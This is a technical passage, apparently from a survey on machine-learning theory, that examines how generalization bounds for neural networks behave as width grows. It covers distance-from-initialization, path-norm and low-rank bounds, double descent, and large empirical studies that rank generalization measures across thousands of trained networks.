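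*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* again uses networks with a single hidden layer, but with easier tasks and greater widths. The tasks were to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in 13,007 MNIST images and airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had from 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST and half that on CIFAR-10. The widest had about 268 million weights, roughly 20,000 for each training image. The study computed the earlier bounds with all their terms and constants, over five random seeds. Each of these bounds exceeded 1 in at least one experiment. A new bound, based on how far each unit's weights moved from their starting values, stayed below 1 in every experiment and hardly changed with width.

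For this result, training stopped as soon as the training error fell below 10%, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. An error of 10% is poor for telling a 1 from a 7, and a network that stops there has moved less from its initial weights than one that fits every example. The 2018 networks had to reach a far lower loss. The study shows that a bound can be informative for a hugely overparameterized network after light training, which is new, but it doesn't cover networks that interpolate their data.

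*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reports a narrower sweep of widths, from 100 to 1,000 units. Between 300 and 700 units, the test error was roughly constant, while the bound based on the number of weights grew in proportion to the width.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Each of these studies changes the width and little else. A bound might fail for one family of networks for reasons unrelated to width, or succeed by accident. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to guard against this by training many networks with different settings. They used three values each for seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the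 total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training at a cross-entropy of about 0.01 and discarded the few networks that never reached it.

They then computed more than 40 measures for each network and used Kendall's rank correlation to test how well each measure ranks the networks by generalization gap. The correlation is the share of network pairs that the measure puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would give, and −1 means that the order is exactly reversed.

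To isolate width, Jiang and his co-authors compared networks that differed only in having 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer, and averaged over all combinations of the other six settings. The right-hand column below converts their correlations into the share of pairs in the correct order.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap when only width changes | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.240 | 38% |
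| Number of weights | −0.171 | 41% |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.166 | 42% |
| PAC-Bayes measure, with the tolerable noise found by trial | −0.086 | 46% |
| Path norm | 0.178 | 59% |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.269 | 63% |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.360 | 68% |

Sharpness is how much the training error rises when the weights change a little in the worst direction. The version in the table is high if even a small change, relative to the size of each weight, pushes the training error above 10%. This version is the best of these measures for width, and it isn't a norm. Spectral complexity does worse than chance, and worse than counting weights, which it was meant to replace.

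The last row is a baseline that Jiang and his co-authors included for comparison. It shows how many pairs someone would order correctly if they knew every network's true gap with an error of about two percentage points. They would get 68% right for networks that differ in width and 86% for networks that differ in depth, so the gaps at different widths were much closer together than the gaps at different depths. The rule "the wider network has the smaller gap" held in only 59% of pairs, while the corresponding rule for depth held in 95%.

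Spectral complexity also did badly for the other settings. Its correlation with the generalization gap was negative for all seven of them and −0.54 over all the networks together. It was especially misleading for dropout, which usually improves generalization but made the norms larger. Smaller batches, which also add randomness to training, had the same effect. Norms therefore depend on the training procedure as well as on the difficulty of the data. This weakens the evidence from the AlexNet experiment, which used plain gradient descent on small batches with fixed settings.

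Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because a theory that is right on average can still be wrong every time in some situation. They trained networks of varying width, depth, learning rate and training-set size to zero training error on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then compared pairs of configurations that differ in one setting. They used ten random seeds per configuration, so each comparison gives 100 pairs of networks. A measure's sign-error is the share of these pairs in which it predicts the wrong direction of change. They judged each measure by its highest sign-error in any comparison.

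Each of the 24 measures they examined was wrong 100% of the time in at least one comparison. For changes in width alone, the worst-case sign-error was close to 1 for every measure. On average, though, a path norm and a PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight did reasonably well for width on CIFAR-10, which agrees with what Jiang and his co-authors found.

Dziugaite and colleagues removed comparisons in which the difference in the generalization gap was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Of the 4,000 comparisons that changed only the width, 328 (8.2%) were left. In the other 92%, widening the network had no detectable effect on the gap across ten runs. They attribute this to the networks being heavily overparameterized at every width.

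Test error falls with width in many individual sweeps, but it more often stays flat once the network fits its data comfortably, and a good bound would stay flat too. The sign-error cannot show how close a bound comes to this, because it treats a measure that rises by 1% and one that rises a hundredfold as equally wrong. For the standard norm bounds, the size of the increase is a bigger problem than its direction. In the MNIST experiment with nine hidden layers, the bound became seven times as large while the error did not change measurably.

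### When a wider network does worse

A network can fit all its training examples only once it reaches a certain width, called the interpolation threshold. As a model grows, test error may first fall, then rise to a peak around this threshold, then fall again, often below its first minimum. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues described this pattern in 2019 and named it double descent.

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and found the threshold near the point where the number of weights equals the number of examples times the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 that is 500,000 weights, or about 160 hidden units. This roughly agrees with the 128 units that were enough in the 2018 experiment, although the two groups trained their networks differently.

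Label noise makes the peak larger. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of many widths for thousands of epochs, replacing up to 20% of the training labels with random ones. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold before falling further. With noisy labels, it rose to a clear peak there. On CIFAR-100, it peaked even without added noise. A network that can only just fit the training set has to change its whole function to fit the wrong labels, while a much wider one can fit them without doing so. The 2018 experiments used clean labels, which may be why Neyshabur and colleagues describe a steady decline with no peak.

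Nakkiran and his co-authors found that the peak mostly disappears if training stops when test error is lowest, before the network has fitted the noise. A penalty on large weights can have the same effect. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), by Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, proves that for certain linear regression problems a well-chosen penalty makes test error fall steadily as the model grows, and reports experiments in which the peak shrinks in neural networks too. The penalty has to be chosen well for each model size, because the peak can remain with a fixed, weak penalty.

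Double descent therefore limits the claim that wider is better. The claim applies to networks well above the threshold, and widening a network just below it can increase test error. The claim also applies to training without much regularization. With good regularization, there is less to gain from making a network far wider than the data require, because width helps partly by reducing the high test error near the threshold, which regularization also reduces.

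### Deep residual networks and language models

The effect of width on test loss also depends on depth. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) varies both in residual networks with normalization layers, the design used in most current large models. Going from narrow to moderate widths reduced test loss substantially, especially in the deeper networks. At small widths, adding layers first lowered test loss and then raised it, while at larger widths added depth was much less likely to do harm. The best depth therefore depends on the width, and varying width at a single depth can mislead about how much width helps.

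In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers over a wide range of sizes. Test loss fell smoothly as the number of weights grew, and within broad limits it made little difference whether the weights went into more layers or wider ones. As in that work, large language models are still commonly trained on most of their text only once or a few times and do not come close to fitting it exactly, so their loss on new text of the same kind is nearly the same as their training loss. Because the gap is so small, extra width improves these models by lowering the training loss, which generalization bounds take as given.

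## Does measuring weights from their starting values remove the effect of width?

In a wide network, most of the weight norm is there before training begins. At the standard starting variance, a first layer with 32,768 units on CIFAR-10 has a Frobenius norm of about 256. None of that norm can reflect noise in the labels, because the starting weights are drawn at random, independently of the data. A bound could therefore leave out the starting weights and depend only on how far training moves the weights from them.

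For a linear function, the bound keeps its usual form when weights are measured from their starting values. Suppose w lies within distance D of a fixed starting vector w₀. The sum in the definition of Rademacher complexity equals Σ ε_i w₀·x_i plus Σ ε_i (w − w₀)·x_i. The first part averages to zero over the random signs, and the second gives the bound DB/√n, which doesn't depend on the length of w₀.

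Measuring weights from their starting values only partly removes the effect of width in networks with one hidden layer. Since 2018, theorists have proved bounds in which the part that comes from training grows at most logarithmically with width. But these bounds also include a term for the starting weights, which at the standard variance grows like √h once the layer's width h exceeds the input dimension.

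### How far each unit moves

In their 2018 paper on overparametrization, Neyshabur and colleagues measured weight movement separately for each hidden unit. Unit j has a row u_j of incoming weights in the first matrix U and a column v_j of outgoing weights in the second matrix V. They call the distance β_j between u_j and its starting value the **unit capacity**, and the length α_j of v_j the **unit impact**.

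In their CIFAR-10 networks, both quantities shrank faster than 1/√h as the hidden layer widened. The squared Frobenius distance ‖U − U₀‖_F² is the sum of the h squared unit capacities, so the total distance also fell, even though ‖U‖_F rose. The trained rows of U were almost perpendicular to their starting values in narrow networks but pointed almost the same way in wide ones. The norm of the output layer V was nearly equal to its distance from initialization, so Neyshabur and colleagues measure V from zero and only U from its starting value.

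Part of the shrinkage follows from the gradient. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, which have size about 1/√h under standard scaling. A given amount of training therefore moves each unit a distance roughly proportional to 1/√h, which leaves the total distance across all h units roughly unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the further decline occurs because an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature the network could need, so training the output layer alone would fit the data. The closer a network is to that limit, the less its hidden weights have to change.

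The total distance depends heavily on how a bound adds up these small movements. If 10,000 units each move by 0.01, the Frobenius distance is 1 and the (2,1) distance is 100. The covering bound uses the (2,1) distance, and the PAC-Bayes bound multiplies the Frobenius distance by √h, which also gives 100.

### The 2018 theorem and its leftover term

Where the covering and PAC-Bayes proofs go layer by layer, Neyshabur and colleagues split the network into hidden units.

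1. Take two networks in the class and one training example. The difference between their outputs is a sum over hidden units.
2. Unit j contributes in two ways. Its outgoing weights may differ, which matters in proportion to the unit's activation. The activation is at most β_j|x| + |u_j⁰·x|, where u_j⁰ is the starting row. The activation itself may also differ, which matters in proportion to the length of the outgoing weights, at most α_j.
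3. Each contribution is now linear in the weights of a single unit, so the bound for linear functions applies to each unit separately. Repeating the replacement for every training example and adding up the units gives

R(loss class) ≤ ((2√(2c) + 2) / (γn)) × Σ_j α_j ( β_j ‖X‖_F + ‖u_j⁰X‖ ).

X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖X‖_F is at most B√n. For ten classes the constant is about 11. The sum contains α_jβ_j for each unit, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖V‖_F × ‖U − U₀‖_F, without a factor of √h.

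This formula holds for limits α_j and β_j that someone fixes before seeing the data, so the proof again needs a list of limits prepared in advance. The difficulty is that there are now 2h limits instead of one or two. A list that covers all combinations with little slack has a length exponential in h, and dividing the failure probability among its entries costs a term that grows with h. The final theorem, without constants and logarithms, is

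gap ≤ √c ‖V‖_F ( ‖U − U₀‖_F ‖X‖_F + ‖U₀X‖_F ) / (γn) + √(h/n).

At h = 32,768 and n = 50,000, √(h/n) is about 0.81. With the constants from the proof, the term is 3√(5h/n), or about 5.4. It exceeds 1 on its own once the layer has more than about 1,100 units. Neyshabur and colleagues call the term small in the range they study, but it is small only relative to the rest of the bound. Even so, their bound was smaller than the VC bound for networks with more than 1,024 units.

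They suspected that the leftover term was an artifact of the proof and gave a second theorem that nearly removes it. The second theorem replaces each Frobenius norm with roughly √h times the largest norm for any one unit. If all units move about equally, the new and old norms agree up to a constant, and the leftover term drops below 0.1 at h = 32,768. If only one unit moves, the new norm at that width is about 67 times the Frobenius distance. The constant in front of the main term is also about seven times as large as in the first theorem.

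### The starting point is not always harmless

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), by Magen and Shamir, examines whether the Frobenius distance can replace the Frobenius norm in general. They consider functions f(Wx), where W is within Frobenius distance 1 of a fixed W₀ and f is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function. Unlike ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, f may combine the units in any way.

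If the starting matrix W₀ is zero, the number of examples needed has an upper bound that doesn't depend on width, although the bound grows exponentially in 1/ε², where ε is the desired accuracy. No such bound exists if W₀ is not zero. For any number m and any ε up to 1/4, Magen and Shamir construct a layer with 2m units that can fit every labeling of m inputs of length at most 1 with margin ε. The starting matrix has a spectral norm of only 2√2 × ε, or about 0.28 for ε = 0.1.

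The construction stores two things in the layer's output. W₀ is essentially the identity matrix with some padding, so W₀x_i records the index of the example. The movement W − W₀ changes part of a single column and adds the list of all m labels to the output. The function f needs both, because it uses the index to look up the right label in the list. The starting weights supply the index while adding almost nothing to the norm.

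A real network applies its activation to each unit separately, which rules out this particular f. For that case, a bound by Daniely and Granot from 2022 covers Lipschitz activations and nonzero starting weights. Their method counts roughly how many bits it takes to describe a function in the class approximately. For one output, the bound is of order

B‖V‖ ( ‖U₀‖ + ‖U − U₀‖_F ) / √n,

with logarithms of the width and the input dimension. The term √(h/n) is gone. Its constants are hard to track, however, so nobody can easily compute the bound for a trained network.

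Magen and Shamir remove the logarithms of width and dimension too, but only for smooth activations, whose slope changes at a rate of at most μ. Write D for ‖U − U₀‖_F. For an activation that is 1-Lipschitz and zero at zero, and apart from logarithms of the norms and of n, their bound is of order

( 1 + ‖V‖B × [ ‖U₀‖ + (1 + μ) D (1 + ‖U₀‖B) ] ) / √n.

For ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, μ is infinite. Smoothing the kink makes μ finite. Making the smoothed bend twice as sharp doubles μ, so the bound at most doubles, whereas the power-series bound of Vardi and colleagues increases enormously under the same change. Whether the smoothness assumption is necessary remained open.

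Neither formula contains h, but both contain the spectral norm ‖U₀‖. Magen and Shamir show that this dependence is necessary. Even if σ leaves its input unchanged, and the weights do not move, and V has length at most 1, the class can contain every linear function of length up to ‖U₀‖, and learning those functions takes a number of examples proportional to ‖U₀‖². At the standard variance, ‖U₀‖ grows with width, so a bound that does not depend on size for a fixed ‖U₀‖ can still rise as an ordinary network gets wider.

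### A path norm for the movement

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, which Lei and Xie revised in April 2026, is the most developed bound of this kind. It allows any Lipschitz activation, including ReLU, and replaces the product of Frobenius norms with a path norm of the movement,

κ = Σ_j Σ_k |v_kj| × (length of u_j − u_j⁰),

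where v_kj is the weight from hidden unit j to output k. A unit counts only if it moved and also affects the output. The path norm is never larger than √c × ‖V‖_F × ‖U − U₀‖_F. It can be much smaller. If there is one output, all output weights are 1/√h and a single unit moves, κ is smaller than the Frobenius product by a factor of √h.

How much smaller κ is than the Frobenius product depends on which units move. Gradient descent moves a unit in proportion to its outgoing weight, so the units that move most also tend to have the largest output weights. If the movement is exactly proportional, the two measures are equal for one output, so early in training κ is probably only modestly smaller. κ is much smaller than the ordinary path norm, which sets U₀ = 0. Before training, κ is zero, while the ordinary path norm is about 1.6√h under standard scaling, or 13 for 64 units and 817 for 262,144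 units.

The proof also avoids the list of 2h limits. Lei and Xie fix limits only for three totals, ‖U − U₀‖_F, ‖V‖_F and κ, which adds almost nothing to the bound. But the proof must then cover every way the movement could be distributed among the units. The argument below is for one output and a 1-Lipschitz activation.

1. Separate the starting features from the change. The output is Vσ(U₀x) plus V(σ(Ux) − σ(U₀x)). The first part is a linear function of the fixed features σ(U₀x), so the linear bound gives (‖V‖/n) × √(Σ_i Σ_j σ(u_j⁰·x_i)²).
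2. Choose a threshold a and consider the units that moved by at most a. There may be h of them, and together they contribute at most √(5h) × a × ‖V‖ × ‖X‖_F / n. Setting a = κ/(√h ‖V‖) cancels the width and leaves √5 × κ‖X‖_F / n.
3. For a unit that moved further than a, write its contribution as |v_j| × (distance moved) × (change in activation per unit of distance). The sum over units is then at most κ times the largest correlation that any single unit's change can have with the random signs.
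4. Bound that largest correlation. The change per unit of distance is awkward when the distance varies, so the proof sorts distances into groups, from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a and so on. Within a group the distance varies by at most a factor of two, which costs a factor of two in the linear bound.

Width survives only in the last step. The largest of many random quantities grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, and here that number is about 2h times the number of distance groups. The whole contribution of the movement is

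κ × [ (2 + √5) ‖X‖_F + c_h ‖XXᵀ‖^{1/2} ] / n,

where c_h is about 2√2 × √ln(2h × number of groups). From 64 to 262,144 units, c_h rises from about 8 to about 12, while the width rises 4,096-fold. The splitting in steps 2 to 4 also explains why the theorem needs no homogeneity. The standard path-norm argument pulls the length of u_j out of the ReLU, and that no longer works once the proof subtracts σ(u_j⁰·x).

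Lei and Xie add a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. Let the total movement be at most R_W and the length of V at most R_V, and let r₀ be the length of the shortest starting row. Then, if R_W ≥ r₀,

R ≥ (R_W − r₀) R_V ‖X‖_F / (4√2 n) + R_V √(Σ_i Σ_j σ(u_j⁰·x_i)²) / (2√2 n).

The first term comes from networks that use only the hidden unit with the shortest starting row. Only that unit's hidden weights move, and all other output weights are zero. The second term comes from networks whose hidden weights do not move. If κ is also limited, the same one-unit construction works with a smaller output weight.

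The upper bound contains a √ln h that the lower bound lacks, so the two match up to a logarithm, whereas the paper's abstract says they match up to a constant. Under standard scaling r₀ is close to 1.41 at any width, so the lower bound limits the movement term only for networks whose total movement exceeds about 1.4.

For one output, the bounds compare as follows. All entries multiply B/(γ√n), without constants, except for the separate term √(h/n).

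| Bound | Charge for moving U | Charge for the starting weights | Explicit width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering (2017) | ‖V‖ × ‖U − U₀‖₂,₁ | ‖U‖ × ‖V − V₀‖ | logarithm | Lipschitz |
| Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) | ‖V‖ × ‖U − U₀‖_F | ‖V‖ × ‖U₀‖ | extra term √(h/n) | ReLU |
| Daniely and Granot (2022) | ‖V‖ × ‖U − U₀‖_F | ‖V‖ × ‖U₀‖ | logarithm | Lipschitz |
| Magen and Shamir (2023) | ‖V‖ × ‖U − U₀‖_F × (1 + μ)(1 + ‖U₀‖B) | ‖V‖ × ‖U₀‖ | none | smooth |
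| Lei and Xie (2026) | κ | ‖V‖ × root-mean-square length of σ(U₀x), for inputs of length 1 | √ln h | Lipschitz |

### Checking the charge for the starting weights

In the two-class experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound stayed below 1 at every width. Lei and Xie attribute this partly to the starting term. They state that the term does not increase with width under Kaiming initialization, which uses the variance that He and colleagues derived, and they report measurements that agree.

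If each first-layer weight starts with variance 2/d, the length of the vector σ(U₀x) grows with width. Lei and Xie scaled every image to length 1, with d = 1,024 inputs, so the sum u_j⁰·x has variance 2/d. ReLU halves its average square, leaving 1/d per unit. Adding up h units gives h/d, so σ(U₀x) has length about √(h/d). For n examples, the quantity in step 1 becomes ‖V‖ × √(h/(dn)). In the exact bound, the factor in front is 2(‖V‖_F + 1), and ‖V‖_F is about 1.41 for an output layer with starting variance 2/h.

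The alternative is to divide by the layer's number of outputs instead of its number of inputs, which makes the first-layer variance 2/h. The squared length of σ(U₀x) is then h × 1/h = 1 at every width. The table shows the starting term of the exact bound for the MNIST task, which has 13,007 examples, assuming that training barely changes ‖V‖_F.

| Hidden units | First-layer variance 2/d | First-layer variance 2/h |
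|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 16,384 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 262,144 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

On the CIFAR-10 task, with 10,000 examples, the term reaches about 0.55 at 131,072 units under variance 2/d. The statement that the term doesn't grow is therefore wrong for the usual version of Kaiming initialization, which sets the variance from a layer's number of inputs and is the default in PyTorch, the software Lei and Xie used. The statement holds only if the variance is set from the number of outputs in the first layer and the number of inputs in the output layer. Using the number of outputs in both layers would give the output weights variance 2, and the term would be about 13 at the largest width.

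The paper does not state which version its experiments use. Its figure compares the starting term with the older ‖V‖ × ‖U₀‖ / √n and shows the largest relative difference for narrow networks, but this does not identify the version because both quantities change by the same factor when the variance changes. The size of the complete bound is more informative. With variance 2/d and a failure probability of 1%, the other terms would add roughly 0.1 to 0.3 at the largest MNIST width before training, for a total of about 0.8 to 1.0. Lei and Xie describe their bound as hardly changing with width, which fits variance 2/h better.

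If the variance was 2/h, the starting rows get shorter as the layer widens, and ‖U₀‖_F is about 45 at every width. The old product of Frobenius norms does not grow with width at initialization either. Subtracting the starting weights would still make the bound much smaller, but the Frobenius bound would have had little of the growth with width that the subtraction was meant to remove. If the experiments instead used variance 2/d, the Frobenius bound did grow with width, and the new bound still has some of that growth.

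The lower bound shows that under variance 2/d this inheritance comes from the class that Lei and Xie study, not from a flaw in the proof. That class includes all output weights up to a given length, and its complexity grows like √(h/d).

A smaller class might avoid the growth. The starting network's output is a fixed function, so it averages out as in the linear case. If the proof also measured V from its starting value V₀, step 1 would contain ‖V − V₀‖ instead of ‖V‖. The features have length √(h/d), so a change in V of order √(d/h) is enough to alter the scores by a fixed amount. If training moved V no further than that, the product would stop growing. The covering bound already measures V this way. In the 2018 networks, which trained to a much lower loss, ‖V‖_F and its distance from initialization were nearly equal, so measuring V from V₀ would help little there.

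### What a bound below 1 guarantees

The bound in the experiment limits the gap between test and training loss for a loss that is stricter than the error rate. The loss on an example is 0 if its score is on the right side of zero by more than 1, 1 if it is on the wrong side, and in between otherwise. The guarantee on the test error is the gap bound plus the average training loss. A network that gives every training example a score of 0.3 on the correct side makes no training mistakes, yet its training loss is 0.7. If the gap bound is above 0.3, the sum exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing about the error.

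This matters because the networks were trained so briefly. With batches of 256 images, even the limit of 20 passes through the MNIST data allows only about 1,000 steps, after which many scores may still be well below 1. Also, random guessing between two equally common classes is wrong only half the time, so an error bound between 0.5 and 1 is weaker than what guessing achieves, though it is not vacuous by the definition.

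So the result is narrower than "non-vacuous for overparameterized networks" suggests. It still improves on the earlier bounds, and the improvement in the movement term does not depend on the variance convention.

The same measurement is missing for networks that fit their data with comfortable margins, which requires the weights to move farther from their starting values. That distance also tends to grow with the number of training examples, which is a separate problem for bounds over a whole class of networks.

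### Larger starting weights

A complexity measure that depends only on the distance from initialization does not account for the starting point itself, which also affects the test error. For example, gradient descent on a linear model changes w only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so any part of w₀ that is perpendicular to all of them never changes.

Suppose each starting weight has standard deviation τ, and a new input x has a part x⊥ outside the span of the training inputs. The part of w₀ outside that span remains after training and adds a random number with standard deviation τ|x⊥| to the prediction for x. With 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 random training inputs and all inputs of length 1, |x⊥| is about 0.71. If the training targets are ±1, τ = 0.1 does little harm, while τ = 2 adds noise of about 1.4 and makes many predictions wrong, even though the training error is zero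 in both cases.

Something similar happens in a network whose weights barely move. Suppose the MNIST network above has standard variances in both layers, and we multiply all its starting weights by s. The untrained network's output then has a standard deviation of about 0.044s² at any width. At s = 5 this is about 1.1, as large as the margin required by the loss. Training cancels this random function on the training images, but it cancels it on new images only to the extent that they resemble the training images.

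The distance from initialization can shrink as s grows. The slope of the score with respect to the first-layer weights is proportional to the output weights, and hence to s, so changing a score by 1 takes about 1/s as much movement. Up to a moderate s, larger starting weights therefore give a smaller distance but a noisier predictor, so comparing the two networks by distance alone would favor the worse one.

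The complete bounds do reflect the problem, because their term for the starting weights grows with ‖V‖ × ‖U₀‖, or like s². This is a good reason to keep that term, even though it makes the bounds depend on width again. The evidence for the distance alone is also mixed. It fell with width in the 2018 networks, but when only the width changed, it ranked the convolutional networks of Jiang et al. less accurately than guessing would.

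### Deeper networks

All the bounds in the table that improve on the covering bound are for networks with one hidden layer, and Lei and Xie list deeper networks as an open problem. Magen and Shamir prove two width-free results for deep networks, but both measure the weights from zero.

The more surprising theorem limits the Frobenius norm only in the first layer and the spectral norm in all the others, and its bound does not depend on width or depth. A first layer with Frobenius norm M stretches at most M²/ε² perpendicular directions by more than a factor of ε, so up to a small error the rest of the network acts on a space of that dimension. Because the theorem allows the rest to be any Lipschitz function on that space, it requires an enormous number of examples. If M and the product of the other spectral norms are both 1, reaching a complexity of 0.1 takes on the order of 10^{100a} examples,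 for some constant a.

Their other result has the usual 1/√n rate and allows any Lipschitz activation applied to each unit separately. However, it requires Frobenius-norm bounds on every hidden layer and depends strongly on depth.

It may be hard to extend the subtraction of the starting weights to deep networks, because the layers after the first apply a function that mixes the units. For general functions of this kind, Magen and Shamir's lookup construction shows that a small distance from a small nonzero start is not enough. Their theorem does not show whether ordinary deep ReLU networks can imitate that construction with small norms.

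## Do bounds that use low rank or learned features stop growing with width?

The bounds that subtract the starting weights improve on older ones only for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, theorists have tried to exploit low rank. A trained layer may use only a few directions of its input, however many units it has. An h × h matrix of rank r maps every input into an r-dimensional space, and about 2hr numbers specify it. With h = 1,000 and r = 10, that is 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

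Using low rank slows the growth with width but doesn't stop it, because 2hr still contains the width h. A bound of this kind stays flat only if the rank r falls as the layer widens.

### Counting the weights of a low-rank layer

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, by Ledent, Alves and Lei, contains the most developed bound of this type. If every layer has width h and rank r, the gap is at most of order

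L√(hr/n),

ignoring logarithms. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to hrL², compared with h²L² for a bound that counts all the weights.

The factor √(hr/n) also appears in the PAC-Bayes and covering bounds, where r is the stable rank. The stable rank is never larger than the rank, but those bounds multiply the factor by B Π‖W_i‖/γ, which can be very large. The rank-based bound moves the product of norms into a logarithm, but its explicit dependence on width is no better.

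A bound that limits only the rank must still grow with width. Suppose a network has two inputs, a number t and the constant 1. Hidden unit j computes σ(a_j t + b_j), which bends at t = −b_j/a_j. The first weight matrix has two columns, so its rank is at most 2 at any width. But h units give the output h bends, enough to fit about h values of t with any labels. A class with rank 2 can therefore have a VC dimension of about h, so its bound must grow at least like √h.

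### Nearly low rank

Trained matrices usually have a few large singular values and many small ones, so their exact rank is high. Ledent and his co-authors handle this with the Schatten formula for p between 0 and 2. Below p = 1 it is called a quasi-norm, because it no longer satisfies the triangle inequality. The bound uses it in the form of a soft rank,

r_p = Σ_k (s_k/s_1)^p,

where s_1 is the largest singular value. At p = 2 this is the stable rank. As p approaches 0, every nonzero singular value contributes 1 and r_p becomes the ordinary rank.

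The proof splits each matrix at a threshold. Few singular values can lie above it if r_p is small, so that part has low rank and the proof counts its parameters. The part below the threshold has a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based covering argument handles it. Choosing the threshold that balances the two costs gives, apart from logarithms and smaller terms,

gap ≤ √( (L/n) × Σ K^{2p/(p+2)} × r_p^{2/(p+2)} × h^{(2p+2)/(p+2)} ), with K = L B Π‖W_i‖/γ.

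The sum runs over layers. At p = 0 the factor K disappears and the formula becomes L√(hr/n). As p rises, the formula depends less on small singular values and more on the norms.

Suppose a layer of width 1,000 has one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.01. Its rank is 1,000, so its term in the sum is a million at p = 0. At p = 1 the soft rank is only 11, and the term is about 49,000 × K^{2/3}. This is smaller than a million only if K is below about 90, and K is often far larger. The theorem holds for all p at once, so we can choose the best p for each layer after training.

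At p = 2 the result is not a pure norm bound. Even if every layer has a soft rank of 1, the formula grows like √h at p = 0 and like h^{3/4} at p = 2. The product of Frobenius norms for such layers does not grow with width if the spectral norms stay fixed.

### When training produces low rank

The clearest theoretical result concerns deep networks without activation functions, where the whole network computes a single matrix A = W_L⋯W_1. Ledent and his co-authors quote a theorem of Dai, Karzand and Srebro from 2021: if the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest possible sum of squared weights that produces A is

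L × Σ_k s_k^{2/L},

where the s_k are the singular values of A. The cheapest arrangement gives each layer an equal share of every singular value, namely s_k^{1/L}. Weight decay on the separate layers therefore acts as a Schatten penalty on A with p = 2/L, and with many layers this penalty comes close to counting the rank.

A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has lower rank than one with exactly two nonzero singular values, both equal to 1. With two layers, their weight decay penalties are 20 and 4, so weight decay favors the second matrix. With ten layers, the penalties are about 16 and 20, so it favors the first.

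For networks with activation functions, the theory covers only special cases and mostly concerns the features, the values a layer computes for the training examples. In very deep networks trained with weight decay, the rank of the features tends toward a "bottleneck rank", roughly the smallest dimension that can represent the data.

Low-rank features do not make the weights low-rank. The random starting weights have full rank, and, as in a linear model, the gradient does not change them in directions that the layer's inputs never use. Weight decay gradually removes the starting weights in those directions by shrinking them at every step. Ledent and his co-authors usually measure weights from zero because subtracting a random starting matrix from a low-rank trained matrix would leave a matrix of full rank.

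### The width experiments

Their experiments were designed to encourage low rank. On MNIST, they used three ReLU layers, placed four linear layers before each, and chose the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more, which is low for MNIST. As the width rose from 300 to 700, the rank-based bounds grew more slowly than the older ones, while the generalization gap stayed about constant.

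Their sweep from 100 to 1,000 units used CIFAR-10 and networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, of which only the fully connected layers got wider. They held all spectral norms at 1 and trained one network per width. For moderate fixed values of p, and without constants and logarithms, the bound behaved as follows relative to its value at width 100:

| Width | Rank-based bound | Test error |
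|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | grew in proportion to width | 27.9% at width 100 |
| 300 to 700 | roughly flat | roughly flat |
| 800 to 1,000 | grew again, less regularly | less stable |

The flat stretch is encouraging, but the bound can't stay flat as width keeps growing. In a square layer with K fixed, a flat bound requires the soft rank to fall like h^{−(p+1)}, which at p = 1 is a factor of more than five between widths 300 and 700. The soft rank is never below 1, so the bound must eventually rise again. Over some range of widths the bound can avoid implying that extra width hurts, but it doesn't imply that wider networks generalize better.

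In the general theorem, the omitted constants multiply the main term by more than 10,000 for 50,000 examples, and Ledent and his co-authors acknowledge that the bounds are vacuous for large networks.

### Using the spectrum of the learned features

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Li and Xu, works with the features directly, so the weight matrices may have full rank. Suppose F holds the features entering a layer, with one column per training example. If we change the layer's weights from W to W′, the output of the network changes by at most

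M × ‖(W′ − W)F‖_F,

where M is the most that the later layers can amplify a change near the trained network. Changes to W in directions that the features don't use have no effect.

If the features occupy r directions, then each of the h units has only r relevant weights, or hr in total. We must also specify which r-dimensional subspace the features occupy, which takes about r(h − r) more numbers. Li and Xu turn this count into a theorem with a prior that they fix before seeing the data. The prior first draws a rank, then a subspace, then weights inside it. The complexity of a trained network is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of all networks that compute nearly the same outputs. As in a PAC-Bayes bound, the result depends on the individual network, but it applies to the network itself without added noise. In simplified form,

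gap ≤ order of √( (1/n) × Σ (inputs + outputs of the layer) × (effective dimension of its features) ).

The effective dimension counts the directions in which the features are large enough to matter, each weighted by a logarithm. The product of spectral norms affects the bound only through M in this effective dimension. A product of 10 million adds about 16 to the weight of each direction, instead of multiplying the bound by 10 million. It also increases the number of directions counted, but only slightly if the features shrink quickly from one direction to the next. Replacing each logarithm with its argument gives a spectral-norm bound of the older kind.

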